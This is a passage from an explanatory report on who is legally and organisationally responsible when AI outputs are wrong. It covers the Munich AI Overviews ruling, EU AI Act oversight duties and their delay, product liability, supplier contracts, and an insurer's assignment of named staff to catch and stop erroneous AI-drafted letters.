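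On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich found Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The case concerned people who had never used the AI system that harmed them. Its summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), none of the sources cited in the summaries made that connection, and the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

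Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, as the Canadian tribunal had with a similar argument. The defence is even weaker here because the publishers were not the readers, and no amount of checking on their part could stop other people from believing the summary. Google planned to appeal, according to the Irish Sun's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, so the ruling may not last. Google had both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a supplier and a deployer.

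### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's online copy of the amended law sets out the provider's duties in *Article 14* and the deployer's in *Article 26*.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in the means for people to oversee the system, or specifies measures for the deployer to take | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
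| Automation bias | Enables those people to stay aware of it | No explicit duty |
| Refusing an output | Makes it possible to ignore, override or reverse any output | Gives the overseers authority to do so |
| Stopping | Provides a stop button or similar procedure | Suspends use if the system may present a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

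These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A main reason was that harmonised standards, the technical specifications companies can follow to show that they comply, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management.

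Some critics wanted more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the demands on high-risk systems as excessive and the amendment as mostly cosmetic. The delay itself gives people who worry about careless review a reason to be disappointed, because organisations will be exempt from these duties for longer.

The delay also means that a private company's high-risk system in service before the new date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply if it launched the same tool a month later. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

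The amendment also softened a duty that covers every deployer. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The insurer could probably meet this duty with a course, although training alone did not protect the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

### Which uses count as high-risk

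Whether a language-model system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, adds decisions on public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance.

| What the language model does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by their CVs | Yes |
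| Marks essays that determine access to a course | Yes |
| Assesses whether a person qualifies for a public benefit | Yes, if used by or for a public authority |
| Estimates whether a borrower will repay | Yes, but not if used to detect fraud |
| Assesses risk to set the price of a person's health insurance | Yes |
| Drafts replies about home-insurance claims | Probably not |
| Answers passengers' questions about fares | Probably not |

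The imaginary insurer's letters about flood damage would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A private insurer's letters refusing medical treatment might also fall outside them, because the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing and does not mention claims. The Act's list is based on the kind of decision being made, so it can leave out a letter that does more harm than many of the systems it covers.

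The details could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for consultation after they were published in May. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could not avoid the rules under the draft by adding a reviewer, since human involvement does not change a system's classification. Another firm, William Fry, notes that one high-risk function makes a whole system high-risk. If the insurer used the same system to draft letters and price health policies, the letters would come under the rules too.

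A deployer can also become a provider under the part of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties for that tool.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment in the offices where the bias occurs. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias.

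In the insurer's case, the software company could put a notice about automation bias on every screen while the insurer gave its clerks three minutes a letter. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat a notice as enough to meet their duty. The failed trial of standing disclaimers suggests that such notices would do little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They also argue that deployers already have an implied duty to address the causes they control, because Article 26 requires competent and supported overseers. This is a sensible reading of the Act, but a court might not adopt it.

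They also warn that a provider trying to avoid blame for automation bias might overcorrect by designing its system to cast doubt on its own answers. Overseers would then reject more good outputs, which would harm the deployer and its customers.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the duties were clearer. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Some decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with the reviewer's choice. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at how quickly the reviewer approved each output and what the provider had told the reviewer about the bias. A log showing that a clerk approved 200 letters in ten minutes would be good evidence that the clerk had not read them.

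An insurer that plants errors among its letters would have much better evidence, but the results could hurt it in court. If it knows that its clerks catch only 30% of errors and changes nothing, a customer's lawyer will want those figures. This gives insurers a reason not to measure, which regulators could remove by treating the failure to measure as a failing in itself. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and suggest that a standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies. Most of the standards are still being prepared, so the standards bodies could adopt this idea.

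Laux and Ruschemeier note that a decision could still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, despite human review, if the machine's output largely determined it. Meeting both articles would therefore not settle every question about a reviewer's role.

### What the supplier answers for

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a clearer claim against the company that made the software. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. A court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market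 after that date.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. A patient who took the wrong drug because of an error in an AI-drafted note might have a claim against the maker of the AI scribe. A customer who lost a flood claim because a letter gave the wrong deadline would instead have to rely on contract law or ordinary negligence. The directive's preamble also excludes information from its definition of "product", so a supplier could argue that a false sentence is bad information rather than defective software.

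Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly to blame. The law would rule out a defence like Air Canada's, but it does not determine how a supplier and a deployer should share liability.

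The contract usually matters most between those two companies. OpenAI has long told users in its terms to check outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Suppliers also commonly cap their liability, often at what the customer has paid over the past year. Suppose the insurer pays €300,000 a year for its model and 140 wrong letters go out each day, at a loss of €200 each. The losses of €28,000 a day would exceed such a cap in 11 days.

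It is partly fair for the supplier to tell the insurer to check, because only the insurer can see the claim file. It is less fair when the supplier advertises the product as saving the time that checking would take. The supplier's terms do not limit what the insurer's customer can claim from the insurer, because the customer never agreed to them. The Product Liability Directive also bars suppliers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

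A supplier's terms may not protect it from regulation. DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment or public-sector decisions. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, these providers may not be able to avoid high-risk status by excluding those uses in their terms.

Warnings have carried more weight in American defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors, but the journalist had also doubted the answer and soon established that it was false. The activist Robby Starbuck settled his suit against Meta in August 2025, so it produced no ruling on the question. In June 2026 Bhardwaj was still urging American courts to hold the makers responsible,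 in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (2026).

The Georgia and Munich decisions can be reconciled because their facts differ. In Georgia, the only reader knew not to rely on the answer, and it did Walters little harm. In the Munich case, Google showed confidently worded summaries to anyone who searched, and readers had no particular reason to doubt them. A warning is a better defence when the reader sees it, understands it and can easily check the answer. Even such a warning does not help a third party whose reputation suffers because readers believe a false answer.

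### Naming people inside the organisation

A company that pays compensation still has to work out which of its decisions to change. This is easier if it has already named the people responsible for those decisions.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most powerful models should assign four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code concerns much larger dangers than a wrong letter, but an insurer could adapt this division of responsibility.

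| Named person | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who owns the system | Whether the model writes letters, and which kinds | Launching it without measured error and detection rates |
| Risk manager | The highest acceptable error rate | Raising the limit because the system failed to meet it |
| Head of claims | Minutes per letter and hourly targets | A workload that leaves no time to open the claim file |
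| Duty manager | When to stop the letters | Waiting after the figures have passed the limit |
| Internal auditor | Which letters and records to test | Accepting the others' figures without checking them |

The executive should not set the error limit alone, since they will usually benefit from a launch. The head of claims needs to be on the list because a workload target can undo everyone else's precautions. In a small firm, one person may have to fill several of these posts, but the auditor should be someone else.

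The duty manager must be able to stop the letters without asking the executive, including on a Friday evening. A rule fixed in advance makes this easier. Suppose the insurer checks 500 random letters a day, usually finds about 10 wrong, and stops sending letters if it finds 20 or more. If the true error rate stays at 2%, chance alone triggers the rule about once in 300 days. If the rate doubles to 4%, the rule has a slightly better than even chance of stopping the letters on the first day, and about a 90% chance within three days. A manager who relied on judgement might wait longer, especially if stopping meant calling in 80 clerks.

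### One wrong letter

Suppose one of the insurer's letters refuses a flood claim worth €12,000 and gives the customer 60 days to appeal, but the policy allows only 30. The customer appeals on day 45, and the insurer rejects the appeal as late.

The insurer is responsible to the customer whatever caused the mistake. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, it owed the customer accurate information, the letter was misleading, and the customer reasonably relied on it. The insurer might argue that it took reasonable care because a clerk had approved the letter. That argument would be weak if the clerk had only three minutes to review it and the insurer had never measured how many errors its clerks catch. The simplest remedy is to accept the late appeal, which puts the customer where a correct letter would have left them.

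Responsibility inside the insurer, and between it and its supplier, depends on how the wrong deadline got into the letter and past the clerk.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The clerk had the time and the file but did not look | The clerk |
| The clerk had no time to open the file | The head of claims |
| The insurer's table of deadlines was out of date | The employee who maintains the table |
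| The supplier changed the model without notice | The supplier |
| The supplier gave notice, but nobody reran the tests | The executive who owns the system |

More than one party can be responsible for the same error. A clerk who had time to open the file may share the blame with whoever left the table out of date, unless that table was the clerk's only source. The insurer should establish what the clerk could see, and how long they had to check it, before deciding who was at fault.

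If the contract required the supplier to give notice of model changes and it gave none, the insurer may be able to recover some of its loss. The insurer should negotiate that clause before it signs, and also secure access to the old model for long enough to test the new one. A small deployer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still run its own tests every morning, which would at least reveal a sudden change.

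### Who could have prevented the error

Responsibility prevents the most errors when it falls on whoever could have prevented them at the lowest cost. Suppose the outdated table puts the wrong deadline into 40 letters a day. Correcting the table takes ten minutes, or about €3 of an employee's time. Having clerks check the deadline in each of the day's 10,000 letters against the original policy, at half a minute per letter, would take 83 hours and cost about €1,670 a day. Punishing the clerks for the 40 wrong letters would push them to rely on these checks, which are the most expensive and least reliable safeguard.

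A clerk working to an hourly target has much less control than the people who chose the model, the workload and the error limit, so those people should bear most of the responsibility. The person who signs should bear more of it when they can easily check an output and refuse it, as most lawyers can with citations.

The main objection to holding the organisation responsible is that the damages may be too small to change a large company's behaviour. Moffatt pursued the claim against Air Canada for nearly 15 months to win $812, and many customers would have given up. If only one misled customer in 50 won that amount, the airline would pay an average of about $16 for each wrong answer, which might be less than the chatbot saved it on staff. Personal accountability can make people check more carefully, as in the student experiment by Skitka and colleagues, and a company's checking can't improve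 unless particular people in it take more care.

This is a good reason to name individuals inside the organisation, including senior ones, but not to make the customer look for the employee at fault. An executive whose pay depends partly on the measured error rate would have a personal reason to give the clerks more time. The insurer can also make up for the weak incentive that results when customers give up. When it finds a wrong deadline in its samples, it could find every letter with the same error and write to all the affected customers without waiting for complaints.
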